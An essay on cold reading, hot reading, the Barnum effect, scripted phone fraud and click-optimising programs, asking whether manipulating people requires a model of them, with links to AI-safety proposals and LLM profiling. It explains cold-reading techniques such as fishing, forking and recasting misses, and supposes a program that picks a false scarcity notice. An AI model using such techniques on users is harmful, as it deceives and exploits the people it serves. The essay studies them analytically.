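# Cold reading, scripted cons and manipulation driven by live feedback

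## Models of a person, feedback from a person, and manipulation

Cold reading is the practice of seeming to know a stranger's life by making likely guesses and following the stranger's reactions. Psychics and stage performers use it. Con artists and phishing gangs, who send fraudulent messages to obtain money or passwords, use a related method. They tell a story that would fit many people's lives and focus on whoever answers. Computer programs now do something similar on websites and in conversation, using people's clicks, purchases and replies as feedback. In all these settings, an influencer affects what a target believes or does, often with very little information about them. The target is called the sitter in a psychic reading and the mark in a con.

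How much an influencer knows is one matter, and how much comes back from the target is another. Four cases combine them differently.

### Four cases

A hot reader secretly collects facts about the sitter before the reading, mostly from ordinary sources, and presents them as insight. In 1938 the magician John Mulholland wrote that mediums checked the telephone book, asked the corner grocer and the neighbours, called at the sitter's home selling magazine subscriptions and, in small cities, read the tombstones in the cemetery. Mediums in the early twentieth century also shared a "Blue Book" of likely seance-goers, with their family histories and dead relatives. Later performers used newer equipment. In 1986 the magician James Randi and the electronics expert Alexander Jason used radio scanners to pick up the wife of the televangelist Peter Popoff as she read out details from the audience's prayer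 cards. Popoff heard her through an earpiece and repeated the details to the audience.

A 2017 sting illustrates the difference between hot reading and cold reading. Sceptics working with Susan Gerbic created Facebook profiles for fictitious people, and Gerbic and the performer Mark Edward attended a show by the medium Thomas John Flanagan under those names. By the sceptics' account, Flanagan relayed details from the profiles as messages from the dead. Gerbic and Edward did not know what the profiles contained, so their reactions could not have guided him to those details. A hot reader knows a great deal about one person and needs only commonplaces about people in general. The reader also sees the sitter's reactions, and performers often mix the two methods, but the facts would be just as accurate without that feedback.

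A cold reader has not researched the sitter and starts with only what anyone could see or hear on meeting them. To make up for this, the reader needs to know a lot about people in general, such as what troubles them at a given age and what brings them to a psychic. During the exchange, the sitter gives a great deal of feedback through words, nods, hesitations and silences.

A form letter to a million people is a template that goes out unchanged or almost unchanged to everyone. Its author knows something about people in general, for instance that most of them have a bank account and would hate to lose access to it, but has only an address and perhaps a name for any one recipient. The author gets no feedback while the recipient reads. A later reply may show that its sender is worth a second message, but it comes too late to change the first.

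The fourth influencer is a program whose only feedback is clicks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a similar algorithm, which tries out variations in a platform's content, interface and notifications and selects those that increase some target behaviour, such as buying a product, voting for a candidate or staying on the platform. Suppose the program starts with no information about people and keeps no record of who is who. It only tallies which variant gets more clicks, and the responses of the first thousand visitors determine what the next thousand see. The program learns a crude fact about visitors in general but nothing about any particular visitor.

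A feedback channel is any route by which the target's reactions reach the influencer in time to change the next move. The cold reader has one with every sitter, and it carries a lot of information. The click program's channel carries very little, and one person's reaction changes the program's move towards someone else. The writer of the form letter has no channel within a single mailing, but gains one by posting the letters in batches and rewriting the text after counting the replies to each batch. The mailing then works like a slow version of the click program.

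### What counts as manipulation

Influence is not manipulative just because it uses knowledge of a person or feedback from them. A doctor may use a patient's whole history to give better advice. A teacher who sees blank faces and goes back a step is adjusting to live reactions, as a psychic does.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness, rather than by offering true and relevant reasons. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion but disagree about what lies between them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. This definition fits hot reading, which stops working once the sitter learns of the reader's research. It fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, because the target usually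 notices them. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure cover nagging but miss tricks such as hot reading.

In 1978 Joel Rudinow joined the two halves in his final definition, under which a manipulator influences someone by "deception or by playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. The definition given above omits the word "supposed", because someone who plays on a supposed weakness has already formed an idea of what the target is like. If manipulation by weakness required such an idea, an influencer without one could at most deceive, and the definition's wording would settle half the question of whether manipulation needs a model of the person. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 account, which treats manipulation as a cluster of typical features with no strict boundary, also leans toward requiring a model, because one of the features is "getting into the target's head". It seems better to define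 manipulation by what the influence does to the target and leave open how the influencer arrived at it.

Intent raises the same difficulty. Suppose one of the click program's variants is a false notice that only two items remain in stock, and it wins on clicks. The program has no purpose of deceiving anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is that manipulation does not require intention. Another is that it does, so the program never manipulates. A third is that a machine manipulates in a looser sense of the word. Michael Klenk traces manipulation to a lack of concern for how one's influence operates, so some machines can manipulate, and a related proposal traces it to a designer who took too little care. Defining manipulation by how the influence works means accepting the first reply. The drawback is that the word usually carries an accusation, and here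 there may be no one to accuse except the designer. But a customer who bought because of the false notice was misled in the same way whether a copywriter or the program chose it.

### Kinds of model

A general model of people is knowledge of what most people believe, want and do. An individual model represents what one particular person knows, wants and is likely to do. The author of the form letter has only a general model, while the hot reader has a fairly detailed individual model.

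Rich (1979) proposed in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* that a program could build a model of an individual user from a small amount of information by drawing on stereotypes, which are bundles of traits that tend to go together. Her program Grundy did this to suggest novels. A few facts about a user call up a stereotype, the stereotype supplies many further guesses, and the program then has to deal with guesses that conflict. Rich recognised that much of a model built this quickly is uncertain. People do much the same when they meet a stranger and draw conclusions from age, accent and clothes, and cold readers do it professionally.

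Borgman and Plute's *User Models for Information Systems* classifies individual models as static or dynamic, stated or inferred, and short-term or long-term. The cold reader's model of a sitter is dynamic and short-term, and much of it is inferred. The hot reader's file is static and need not change with what the sitter does during the reading. A dynamic model of one person requires a feedback channel with that person, so the click program, which pools feedback from its visitors, cannot form one.

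A model of a person is explicit if someone built it in or can read it off as a separate part, like the mediums' Blue Book or a customer database. It is implicit if it exists only in how a system behaves or in its learned weights, the numbers inside a machine-learning system that training adjusts. Implicit models are hard to keep out of a system. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of designing a mass transit system. Because people will ride it, the task carries information about them. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it.

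The term "implicit model" is too loose to settle arguments about manipulation. If every influencer that succeeds counts as having an implicit model of its targets, then "manipulation requires a model" is true by definition and excludes nothing. The click program is hard to classify because its tally reflects something about human beings but doesn't help with untried variants. The case for an implicit model would be much stronger for a system whose success carried over to new messages and new kinds of people.

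### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. The phrase comes from work on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used it to mean attributing states such as purpose, knowledge or doubt to oneself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do.

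Theory of mind is different from having a model of an individual. A shop's record of one customer's purchases is a model of an individual, but it doesn't represent the customer's beliefs or desires. Someone writing a fraudulent letter may use theory of mind without modelling any particular person, by reasoning that a recipient who believes the bank has frozen an account will want to act at once.

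Many correct predictions about what a person will do require no model of their beliefs. In the classic test, Sally puts her marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the listener has to say where she will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to answer correctly, with no thought about Sally's beliefs. They therefore separate three kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind maps cues about mental states onto behaviour. Causal theory of mind treats mental states as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding in a live interaction to choose an action that will change what the other person thinks, and so what they do.

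One example is someone who wants to persuade a friend to go vegan. A planner finds out whether the friend cares about animals, the environment or time spent cooking, and picks the argument accordingly. But a persuader can also succeed with a memorised argument, a rhetorical technique or a fact that is new to most people, none of which requires attention to the friend's mind. Moore and colleagues conclude that success in open-ended persuasion is poor evidence of theory of mind. Likewise, a psychic's success in impressing a sitter is poor evidence that the psychic has modelled the sitter's mind.

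### When the knowledge goes in, and who holds it

Discussions of these cases tend to conflate two more questions. One is whether the knowledge is used during the exchange or was built in beforehand, and the other is who holds it.

Telephone fraud shows why we should separate a model of a person from the feedback that person gives. The caller reads from a script that lists what to say next for each expected reply. The mark's answers determine the next line, so the caller is using feedback. Whoever wrote the script, perhaps months earlier, understood why a frightened person responds to that line, but the caller may not understand this at all. Someone who observed only the call could conclude that feedback alone was enough to manipulate the mark.

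The target can also hold some of the knowledge. Suppose a cold reader mentions an unfinished matter with an older man, and the sitter immediately thinks of a quarrel with her late father. Only she knew about the quarrel, so the meaning came from her, but she may later remember it as coming from the reader.

| Case | Put in beforehand | Comes in during the exchange | Who holds the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
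| Hot reader | Facts about the sitter | Reactions, which the reader can ignore | The reader, or an assistant who did the research |
| Cold reader | General knowledge of people | The sitter's words, face and silences | The reader, and the sitter for the particulars |
| Form letter | The author's general knowledge, fixed in the text | Nothing | The author, and the recipient who finds that the text fits |
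| Click program | Whatever the writers of the variants knew about people | Clicks, pooled over many visitors | The writers, with a tally in the program |

If human copywriters wrote the variants in the last row, the program doesn't start from nothing. It chooses among messages that already reflect a general model of people, so its success is partly due to the copywriters. A program that generated its variants at random would be a purer test, but probably a much slower one.

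We can now state more precisely the question that cold reading, scripted cons and click-driven programs raise. When the target's reactions are available, which of these kinds of knowledge can an influencer do without: the general model, the individual model, or theory of mind? If an influencer seems to manage without one, is that knowledge really absent, or did an author or the target supply it?

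Whether manipulating people requires a model of them matters to researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of them propose building AI that does not model humans, partly because, as *Thoughts on Human Models* argues, manipulating people is much easier with a good psychological model of them. The proposal would protect people less if a system could manipulate them using only their reactions.

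## The Barnum effect: statements that fit almost everyone

An influencer who knows nothing about a particular person can still say things about them that are probably true, because many things are true of nearly everybody. A Barnum statement is a personality description that is vague or common enough to fit almost everyone, but that people accept as written about them. Psychics use these statements, and horoscopes contain many of them. Psychologists have studied them since the 1940s, mostly by giving people a printed text and asking how accurate it is. The text can't change in response to the reader, so these experiments show what an influencer can do with a general model of people, without an individual model or a feedback channel.

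### Forer's classroom experiment

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment Forer ran on his introductory psychology class. He had mentioned a personality test, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, and the students asked to take it. The test asks about the hobbies, reading, job duties and secret ambitions of one's ideal person. Thirty-nine students filled it in, and Forer promised each of them a short personality sketch after he had examined their answers. A week later each student received a typed sketch with their name on it.

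Forer gave every student the same personality sketch, with most of its 13 statements taken from an astrology book sold at newsstands. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Others mentioned unused abilities, insecurity behind a disciplined surface, and being sociable at some times and reserved at others. To stop the students from comparing papers, he handed them out on the day of a quiz, when sitting two seats apart would not seem odd.

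Before learning of the trick, the students rated from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect) how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. Forer printed the distribution of ratings but no mean. The means calculated from his figures are 4.31 for the test and 4.26 for the sketch, both of which round to the 4.3 that later accounts quote. Thirty-four of the 39 students gave the sketch a 4 or a 5.

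On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements, which came from an astrology book, but acceptance varied widely between statements. All but one student agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, and 18 were unsure.

The students rated the test even higher than the sketch. Those who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but Forer found no such link with their ratings of the test. Nearly all of the test ratings were 4 or 5, which left little room for a link to appear. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, and so had good evidence that the test had failed, but still gave the test a 4.

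Three weeks later Forer asked the class to recall their ratings. Of the 32 students present, eight remembered rating the sketch lower than they had, and none remembered rating it higher. He attributed this to wounded pride. His experiment had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have rated the same text lower had they known its source.

### Meehl's name for the effect, and why hits are cheap

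Meehl proposed the name "Barnum effect" in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956). He took it from his colleague Donald Paterson's phrase "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum". Barnum was an American showman whose formula for success, according to Dickson and Kelly's review *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985), was always to have a little something for everybody.

Meehl was criticising his fellow clinical psychologists rather than the public. He thought many of their reports fitted patients only because the contents were trivial, as when a psychologist writes that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others. He also noticed that a report full of safe statements can hide a few risky guesses and make them seem more credible.

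His argument rests on base rates, meaning how common a trait is in a population. If a test detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, it will misclassify 15 of every 100 patients in a clinic where 10% are psychotic. A clinician who ignored the test and called nobody psychotic would misclassify only 10.

The same reasoning applies to traits that most people have. Suppose that ten statements are each true of 85% of people, and every reader gets a sheet listing all ten. Readers will find 8.5 statements true on average. If the statements hold independently of one another, about 82% of readers will find at least eight true, and about 20% will find all ten true. The writer doesn't need to know anything about the individual readers. Because the sheets are identical, a judge who tried to match a thousand of them to their owners would get one right on average, by luck.

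Accuracy is the share of the statements that are true of the reader. Information is how far the statements narrow down who the reader could be. Suppose the reader comes from a city of 100,000 people and all ten statements are true of her. If each statement is true of 85% of people, independently of the others, about 19,700 people in the city fit all ten. If each were true of half the population, about 98 would.

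Two methods can be equally accurate but give different amounts of information. Suppose 85% of people have a trait, and a test for it gives the right result for 85% of those who have it and 85% of those who don't. The test is right 85% of the time, but so is telling everyone that they have the trait. However, 97% of people who test positive have the trait, compared with half of those who test negative. Someone who counts only hits will see no difference between the test and the blanket statement.

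A person's answers to the printed sheet give information about her that the sheet itself lacks. Someone who rejects one of the ten statements, for example, is in a minority of 15%. In Forer's class, students gave their answers after the sketch was finished, so the answers could not improve it. A psychic hears them during the reading and can use them to improve it.

### What raises acceptance

Most later researchers followed Forer's procedure. They gave people a test, waited, handed everyone the same text and asked how accurate it was. By varying one element at a time, they could find out what affected the ratings.

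The Barnum effect depends partly on whether people believe the text is about them. In 1972 Snyder and Larson told one group of students that a personality sketch had been derived specifically for them, and another group that the same sketch was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Dickson and Kelly list six later reports of the same result and two studies that found no significant difference, though the results of both were mostly in the same direction. People also tend to rate "their" sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general.

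People also accept flattering descriptions more readily. Sundberg found in 1955 that the most accepted descriptions contained five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, while the least accepted had a ratio of two to one. Later experiments that varied the favourable content directly mostly confirmed the effect. But flattering statements may also be true of more people, or at least more people may say they are. Making a sketch less flattering therefore usually changes its base rate too, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in acceptance is due to vanity.

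The standing of the source matters less than one might expect. The table gives mean accuracy ratings from experiments that Dickson and Kelly review.

| What the experimenters varied | Mean rating (number of people) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the interpretation (Ulrich and colleagues, 1963) | Psychologist 4.38 (57); inexperienced student 4.05 (79) | No |
| Who gave the interpretation (Snyder and Larson, 1972) | Clinical psychologist 4.6 (20); graduate student 4.6 (20) | No |
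| Kind of assessment (Snyder, 1974) | Projective test, such as inkblots 4.54 (26); interview 4.36 (28); objective test 4.22 (27) | Yes |
| Whether the test was serious (Collins and colleagues, 1977) | Valid test 4.06 (16); satirical test 3.84 (13) | No |
| Whether the test was supposed to be valid (Lattal and Lattal, 1967) | "Valid" 4.29 (24); "invalid" 3.55 (27) | No |

Most of these groups are small, so the studies could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size. The review also describes a 1975 experiment by Orpen and Jamotte, in which groups of 29 gave a mean rating of 3.48 when they believed that a psychologist or a computer had analysed their test, and 2.37 when they believed that a fellow student had. Dickson and Kelly report this difference as not significant, which is hard to believe for a gap of that size, so there may be a misprint. The effect of status is clearer for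 criticism, which people accept more readily from someone they regard as an authority.

Several other factors made little or no difference. Men and women gave similar ratings, and a computer printout did no better than handwriting. A longer test did not make the result more convincing, and in one experiment the group that took the shortest test rated their profiles the most accurate.

*Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (*Teaching of Psychology*, 2024) confirms the basic effect with many more people. Before their first course on psychological measurement, 2,269 psychology students took a brief fake test online. Eighty-five per cent rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% said they would be willing to use it as psychologists. These ratings correspond to Forer's question about the test, not the one about the sketch.

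In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) showed 238 people made-up predictions about how they would behave as investors, attributed to an AI system, astrology and a personality test. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones. On a seven-point scale, people rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI's, and the personality test's about as valid as the AI's. They rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, so the content of the prediction mattered more than its supposed source.

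People in this study also rated the predictions as slightly more personalised than valid. Those who scored higher on analytic thinking were no less likely to believe them. People interested in investing believed them more.

### Profiles written by AI

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can write a different profile for every reader. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people held 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second model then scored the participants on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. The participants also filled in a standard questionnaire on the same traits and rated the results of both methods.

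Participants rated both sets of scores about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, although the two sets agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Even on agreeableness, where the methods gave significantly different scores, participants rated them about equally accurate. The conversations probably picked up something about each person. But the high ratings can't show how much of each profile was specific to the reader, because nobody received a generic profile or someone else's for comparison, and Forer obtained ratings close to 4 out of 5 with text from an astrology book.

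*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) examines whether real personalisation makes AI messages more welcome. Whether a message was fitted to the reader's personality traits had no detectable link to how the reader rated it. But people who received a larger share of fitted messages saw the messages as more personalised and less generic.

Many people in China now ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes the accuracy users report largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the tendency of people to notice whatever supports what they already believe. It adds that people are more likely to post about an uncanny prediction than a dull or mistaken one. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), about 61% of posts were positive, but 36% expressed scepticism, and the sceptical users often asked whether the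 chatbot was saying nice things on purpose. Since people choose what to post, these figures are weak evidence of how often users overall find the predictions accurate.

### The objection that the statements are true

Dickson and Kelly disagree with the frequent description of people in these experiments as gullible. People accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with, but hardly anyone would accept being told they have one brown eye and one grey one. In a 1984 study by Harris and Greene, students received genuine feedback from a personality test, feedback based on the opposite of their scores, and Barnum statements. They rated the Barnum statements as the most accurate and the least individual. People can often tell that a description is not unique to them when researchers ask directly.

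This objection is right about each statement taken by itself. A student who agrees that she tends to be critical of herself has made no mistake. But the objection doesn't explain why the same words seem more accurate when someone says they are "for you", since the label doesn't make them truer.

A correct description is evidence for a test only if a worthless test would have been less likely to produce it. If ten statements are each true of 85% of people, a worthless test scores 8.5 on average, so a score of 8 or 9 is no reason to trust the test. Forer's students judged the statements fairly, but they wrongly concluded that the test worked because he had falsely told them that the sketch came from their answers.

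Some people also accept statements that are not true of them. Marks and Kammann reported in 1980 that students accepted specific, inaccurate feedback to some extent, though they did not rate it very highly. In a 1974 experiment by Delaney and Woodyard, people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low on dominance and love of change, then completed a personality questionnaire. Those described as high rated themselves higher on these traits. The profile changed how people saw themselves, or at least how they answered, so a description that does not fit at first may fit somewhat better after a person reads it.

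### Answers with no content

Forer's sketch contained real knowledge about people in general. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave students advice that contained none, in an experiment described in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He told ten undergraduates that they were trying out a new way of getting advice on personal problems. Each student explained a problem to a supposed trainee counsellor in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. The counsellor gave answers that had been set in advance using a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student disconnected the intercom and recorded what he or she made of it.

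The students mostly found the advice sensible. One asked whether he should keep seeing a girlfriend of a different religion, given his father's unease. When the counsellor's "yes" surprised him, he suggested that the counsellor perhaps did not know his father well enough. Other students reinterpreted earlier answers in the light of later ones, taking contradictions as changes of mind or subtler advice.

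The counsellor had no model of the individual student and used no general model of people to choose the answers. The students' words came through the intercom but had no effect on the next reply, so there was no feedback channel either. The students supplied all the particulars by choosing the problem, asking questions to which either answer would make sense, and working out the reasons behind the answers. Garfinkel needed some knowledge of students to create a setting in which they expected to be understood.

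Garfinkel had only ten students and no comparison group, and his evidence consists of their comments. The experiment is still good evidence that someone can seem to understand a person without knowing anything about them. It doesn't show that someone could steer a person this way, because random answers may well influence what a student does, but not in a direction anyone has chosen. A counsellor who wanted the student to leave his girlfriend would have had to listen to each question and choose the answer that pointed towards a break-up.

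ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, did respond to what people said. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published it in 1966, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for words on a list and applied a rule attached to the most important one it found. If a user typed "I am worried about my exams", a rule could take the words after "I am", change "my" to "your" and ask, "How long have you been worried about your exams?" When it found no listed word, it told the user to go on or returned to something she had mentioned earlier.

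Weizenbaum made his program play a therapist because a therapist can ask naive questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a reason. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) quotes his conclusion about "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

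ELIZA kept a few of the user's phrases but had no model of what she in particular knew or wanted. Feedback from her partly made up for this, because a reply that contains her own words is bound to be about her. The script contained the general knowledge: Weizenbaum had expected people to talk to a therapist about their mothers and fathers, so he wrote rules for those words.

Part of the effect may come from getting a reply at the right moment. Reinecke and colleagues describe a study in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a furry box that answered with meaningless beeps whenever a reply was due. When the box then rotated, the infants followed its "gaze", as they do with people but usually not with objects. Reinecke and colleagues infer that language models, which do far more than take turns, are likely to give people of any age the impression of a mind.

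## Cold reading: how a reader uses the sitter's reactions

ELIZA's replies seemed attentive because they contained the user's own words, so *Cold Reading* (Hyman, 1977) called the program's therapist script "a primitive cold reader". A human reader also repeats people's words to them, but can see their faces and clothes, remember what they said ten minutes ago, and knows far more about how people live. Ray Hyman, a psychologist who had read palms for money as a teenager, set out the method in 13 rules so that others could try it and find out how easily it convinces people.

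The simplest kind of reading is a "stock spiel", a memorised string of Barnum statements that doesn't depend on the sitter's reactions. Roe and Roxburgh, in *An Overview of Cold Reading Strategies*, put the stock spiel near the bottom of a hierarchy that rises with the amount of information the reader gets from the sitter. The higher levels are, in order, sorting the sitter into a type by her appearance, following her unspoken reactions (which they call true cold reading), and using what she says (warm reading). Readers move up and down the hierarchy during a session, depending on what the sitter gives them. Roe and Roxburgh worked from manuals that professional fake psychics write for one another, and from a day with one such professional, whom they call Michael Anderson. They filmed him reading for three women, two of whom received their readings very well, and then reviewed the footage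 with him.

### Setting the terms

A cold reader does much of the work before making the first guess. Hyman advises the reader to be modest and to tell the sitter that the reading's success depends as much on her as on him. The reader explains that messages may come through imperfectly, so she should try to interpret them in terms of her own life. Hyman considers this the most important of his rules. If a statement fails, the sitter has already agreed that the fault may be hers. She also searches her memory for something that matches each statement, and later remembers the match instead of the vague words that prompted it. The British mentalist Ian Rowland calls this stage the "set-up" in his handbook, *The Full Facts Book of Cold Reading*, and describes eight ways of getting the sitter to cooperate.

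Asking the sitter for something makes the reading seem to be about her. Hyman (2012), in *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop*, reports an experiment in which C. R. Snyder gave people the same horoscope with three different explanations. They rated its fit at 3.24 out of 5 when he called it generally true of people, 3.76 when they thought he had used their year and month of birth, and 4.38 when they thought he had used the exact day. A reader who holds the sitter's ring or studies her palm gains credibility in the same way, even though neither provides useful information.

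Studying a palm also gives the reader time to think, and holding the sitter's hand lets him feel it move. He can say there isn't time to cover everything, explain that the heart line concerns love, the fate line work and money, and the health line health, and ask where to begin. Her choice shows what is on her mind, although she may not notice that she has told him anything.

### First guesses from age, dress and speech

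Hyman retells a story from the magician John Mulholland about a woman who visited a character reader in the 1930s. She was about 30 and wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind then advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader assumed she had come about love or money, as most of his female clients did. He took the dress and ring to mean that her husband had recently died. The jewellery suggested she had been comfortable while her husband lived, and the cheap dress suggested he had left her with nothing. The shoes suggested she now had a job that kept her on her feet all day. The reader concluded that another man had proposed to her and that she felt guilty about remarrying so soon, and he told her to go ahead with the marriage.

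Each step applies a general belief about people to one person, and most of the clues have other explanations. She might have inherited the jewellery, or worn black for work. The last step is the weakest, because nothing in her clothes pointed to a proposal. The reader may have made a lucky guess, or the story may leave out that he mentioned another man and watched her face. Magicians also have little reason to retell the readings that went wrong.

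A reader with no such clues can still start from the sitter's age. In one scheme that Roe and Roxburgh quote, people up to their mid-twenties worry mainly about sex and relationships, and those up to their mid-thirties about jobs, money and the home. Worries about children's futures and ageing parents come next, and from about 45 people worry about their own health and marriage. Hyman recommends studying opinion polls and official statistics, because a person's home region, education and parents' occupations help predict how she votes and what she believes.

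The sitter gives away the most at the start. Anderson told Roe and Roxburgh that he learned a great deal while a client came in, greeted him and sat down, because she did not think the reading had begun and so was not on her guard.

### Common-case guesses, and many at once

Some guesses sound specific but fit many people. Manuals suggest guessing the death of an older man with a heart condition, a divorce affecting someone the client knows well, or, for a woman, hair that used to be much longer or shorter. Rowland's list includes a box of unsorted photographs, expired medicines and a garment bought but never worn. Unlike Forer's statements about character, these guesses name an object or an event, so a hit seems harder to explain by luck.

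The usual explanation is that people don't realise how common such things are. Susan Blackmore tested this with a survey of British newspaper readers. Almost a third agreed with each of several statements, such as that they had a scar on their left knee or had been to France in the past year. But they estimated that these things were more likely to be true of other people than of themselves, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Perhaps sitters can judge how common a scar is when a researcher asks, but don't consider it during a reading.

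A reader who offers many guesses can expect some to be right. If each has a one-in-three chance of being true and they are independent, five guesses give an 87% chance of at least one hit. An audience improves the odds. A name with a 1 in 20 chance of meaning something to any one person has about a 64% chance of meaning something to at least one of 20 people. Roe and Roxburgh cite a medium who gave 72 first names in a single show.

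Rowland demonstrated the method on American television in 2002, before 20 volunteers who believed they were testing his psychic abilities. According to Skeptic's *How to Convince People You Are Psychic*, he had memorised the most popular names in North America over the previous 45 years or so. He calls a name such as Michael a "Russian doll" statement because it may belong to someone present, a dead relative, or a friend of either. He offered "Karen", which was the name of a volunteer's cousin's granddaughter. His guess about an out-of-date calendar moved one woman to tears. By his own count he made connections with seven of the 20. The programme showed ten minutes of a 30-minute session, so viewers could not tell how many guesses had failed.

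A reader facing an audience first uses reactions to find out whom to talk to. Rowland did not need to know who had lost a Michael, because the volunteers identified themselves. In *Spirit Mediums and the Art of Suggesting Stories* (2024), the anthropologist Matt Tomlinson describes something similar at Spiritualist meetings, where mediums offer signs and audience members recognise their own dead in them.

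### Questions that pass for statements

Hyman calls it "fishing" when the reader gets the sitter to supply information without noticing. The reader phrases a statement as a question and waits. For example, he might say he is getting something about a car crash. A sitter who answers "Yes, my brother" has told him who was involved, which would have been very hard to guess. The reader then speaks as though he had meant the brother all along.

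A reader may also ask about one subject to learn about another. If the reader asks whether someone in the family has been ill recently, the sitter will probably think the question is about health. But if she replies that her husband had flu, the reader learns that she has a husband and can safely talk about marriage.

Roe and Roxburgh distinguish true cold reading from warm reading partly by the kind of question the reader asks. A cold reader already has several ways to continue in mind and needs only a nod to choose between them. A warm reader can ask questions without knowing the possible answers, such as what the sitter's children are called. Warm reading relies more on the sitter's willingness to talk, and it gives the reader facts that no list of common cases would contain.

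### Following a reaction

A reader introduces a topic in general terms, watches the sitter's reaction, and either develops the topic or moves to another. Rowland calls this "forking". In Anderson's filmed readings, a guess about a holiday developed differently for two women. When one reacted negatively, the holiday became just a day out with friends. When the other showed great interest, it became a trip outside Europe, perhaps to India or Egypt, with a camel ride around the pyramids. Each woman is likely to remember only the final, specific-sounding statement, not the choices that led to it.

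The reader can also wait for agreement before strengthening a claim. In a televised sitting analysed by the researcher P. Greasley, a medium suggested that a man would have been a bit hesitant about spiritualism. When the man's mother agreed, the medium said he would have thought it was a load of rubbish, and she agreed again. If she had rejected the milder claim, the medium could have avoided making the stronger one.

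Most of the signals are ordinary ones that listeners use to encourage a speaker. Sitters smile, nod, murmur and lean forward when interested, and frown or look away when not. The manuals add dilated pupils and changes in breathing, though Roe and Roxburgh suspect that the subtler cues are less useful than the manuals claim. Some readers use props to make reactions easier to notice. A glass-topped table lets the reader see the sitter's hands and feet, and a slightly rusty swivel chair squeaks when she shifts her weight. A reader who forbids recording but allows notes can tell when he has said something important, because the sitter writes it down.

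People differ in how they show agreement, so one manual recommends starting with harmless questions, such as whether the sitter has had a reading before and whether any of it came true. Her answers show the reader how she looks when she agrees or disagrees.

### Recasting a miss and returning a fact

When a guess fails, the reader can go on to the next or widen the failed guess until it fits. Roe and Roxburgh quote a reader's patter that begins with someone close to the sitter who wears a uniform. If she knows nobody like that, the reader suggests it might be a nurse's uniform. If that fails too, he suggests it might be a person in uniform who brings news, which would cover whoever delivers the post.

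Sitters do some of the work of fitting a reading to their lives. Around 1990, Hyman took calls on an American radio station as a psychic called "Mr. X". He told the first caller, Julie, that a new opportunity was opening up for her and that she was afraid to leave the security of what she knew. Julie said this was remarkably accurate, although the opportunity was really her husband's. The host pointed out that what affects her husband affects her, and she agreed.

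Roe and Roxburgh found virtually no experimental evidence that clients of psychics remember accurate statements better than inaccurate ones, though the idea is plausible and writers on cold reading often repeat it. Inaccurate statements may do little harm simply because sitters never count them.

The last technique is to repeat what the sitter has said as if it were new. After the sitter mentions a fact, the reader changes the subject, makes general statements for a while, and then restates the fact in different words. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for about 75% of the time. Afterwards she insisted that she had not said a word, and praised the reader for telling her things that she had told the reader. This is a single case, but it shows how badly someone can misjudge who supplied the information in a conversation.

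### A short reading, line by line

The following exchange is invented. Ruth is about 50, wears a wedding ring and has come alone on a weekday afternoon. The reader has only her first name.

| The reader's words, and Ruth's reaction | What the reader knew | What Ruth gave away | What happened to the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There's a decision hanging over you. Is it work, or something at home?" Ruth looks up at "home". | Many people who pay for a reading have something to decide. | The trouble is at home. | "Home" kept, "work" dropped. |
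| "I have an older man here. A father?" Ruth says flatly that her dad died years ago. | At 50, many people have lost a parent. | Her father is dead, and he isn't why she came. | The father dropped as a subject. |
| "Yes, he's standing back. He's pointing to a lady." Ruth says, "That'll be Mum," and her eyes fill. | If the father isn't the worry, the mother may be. | It is her mother, and it upsets her. | The miss recast: the father is now a messenger. |
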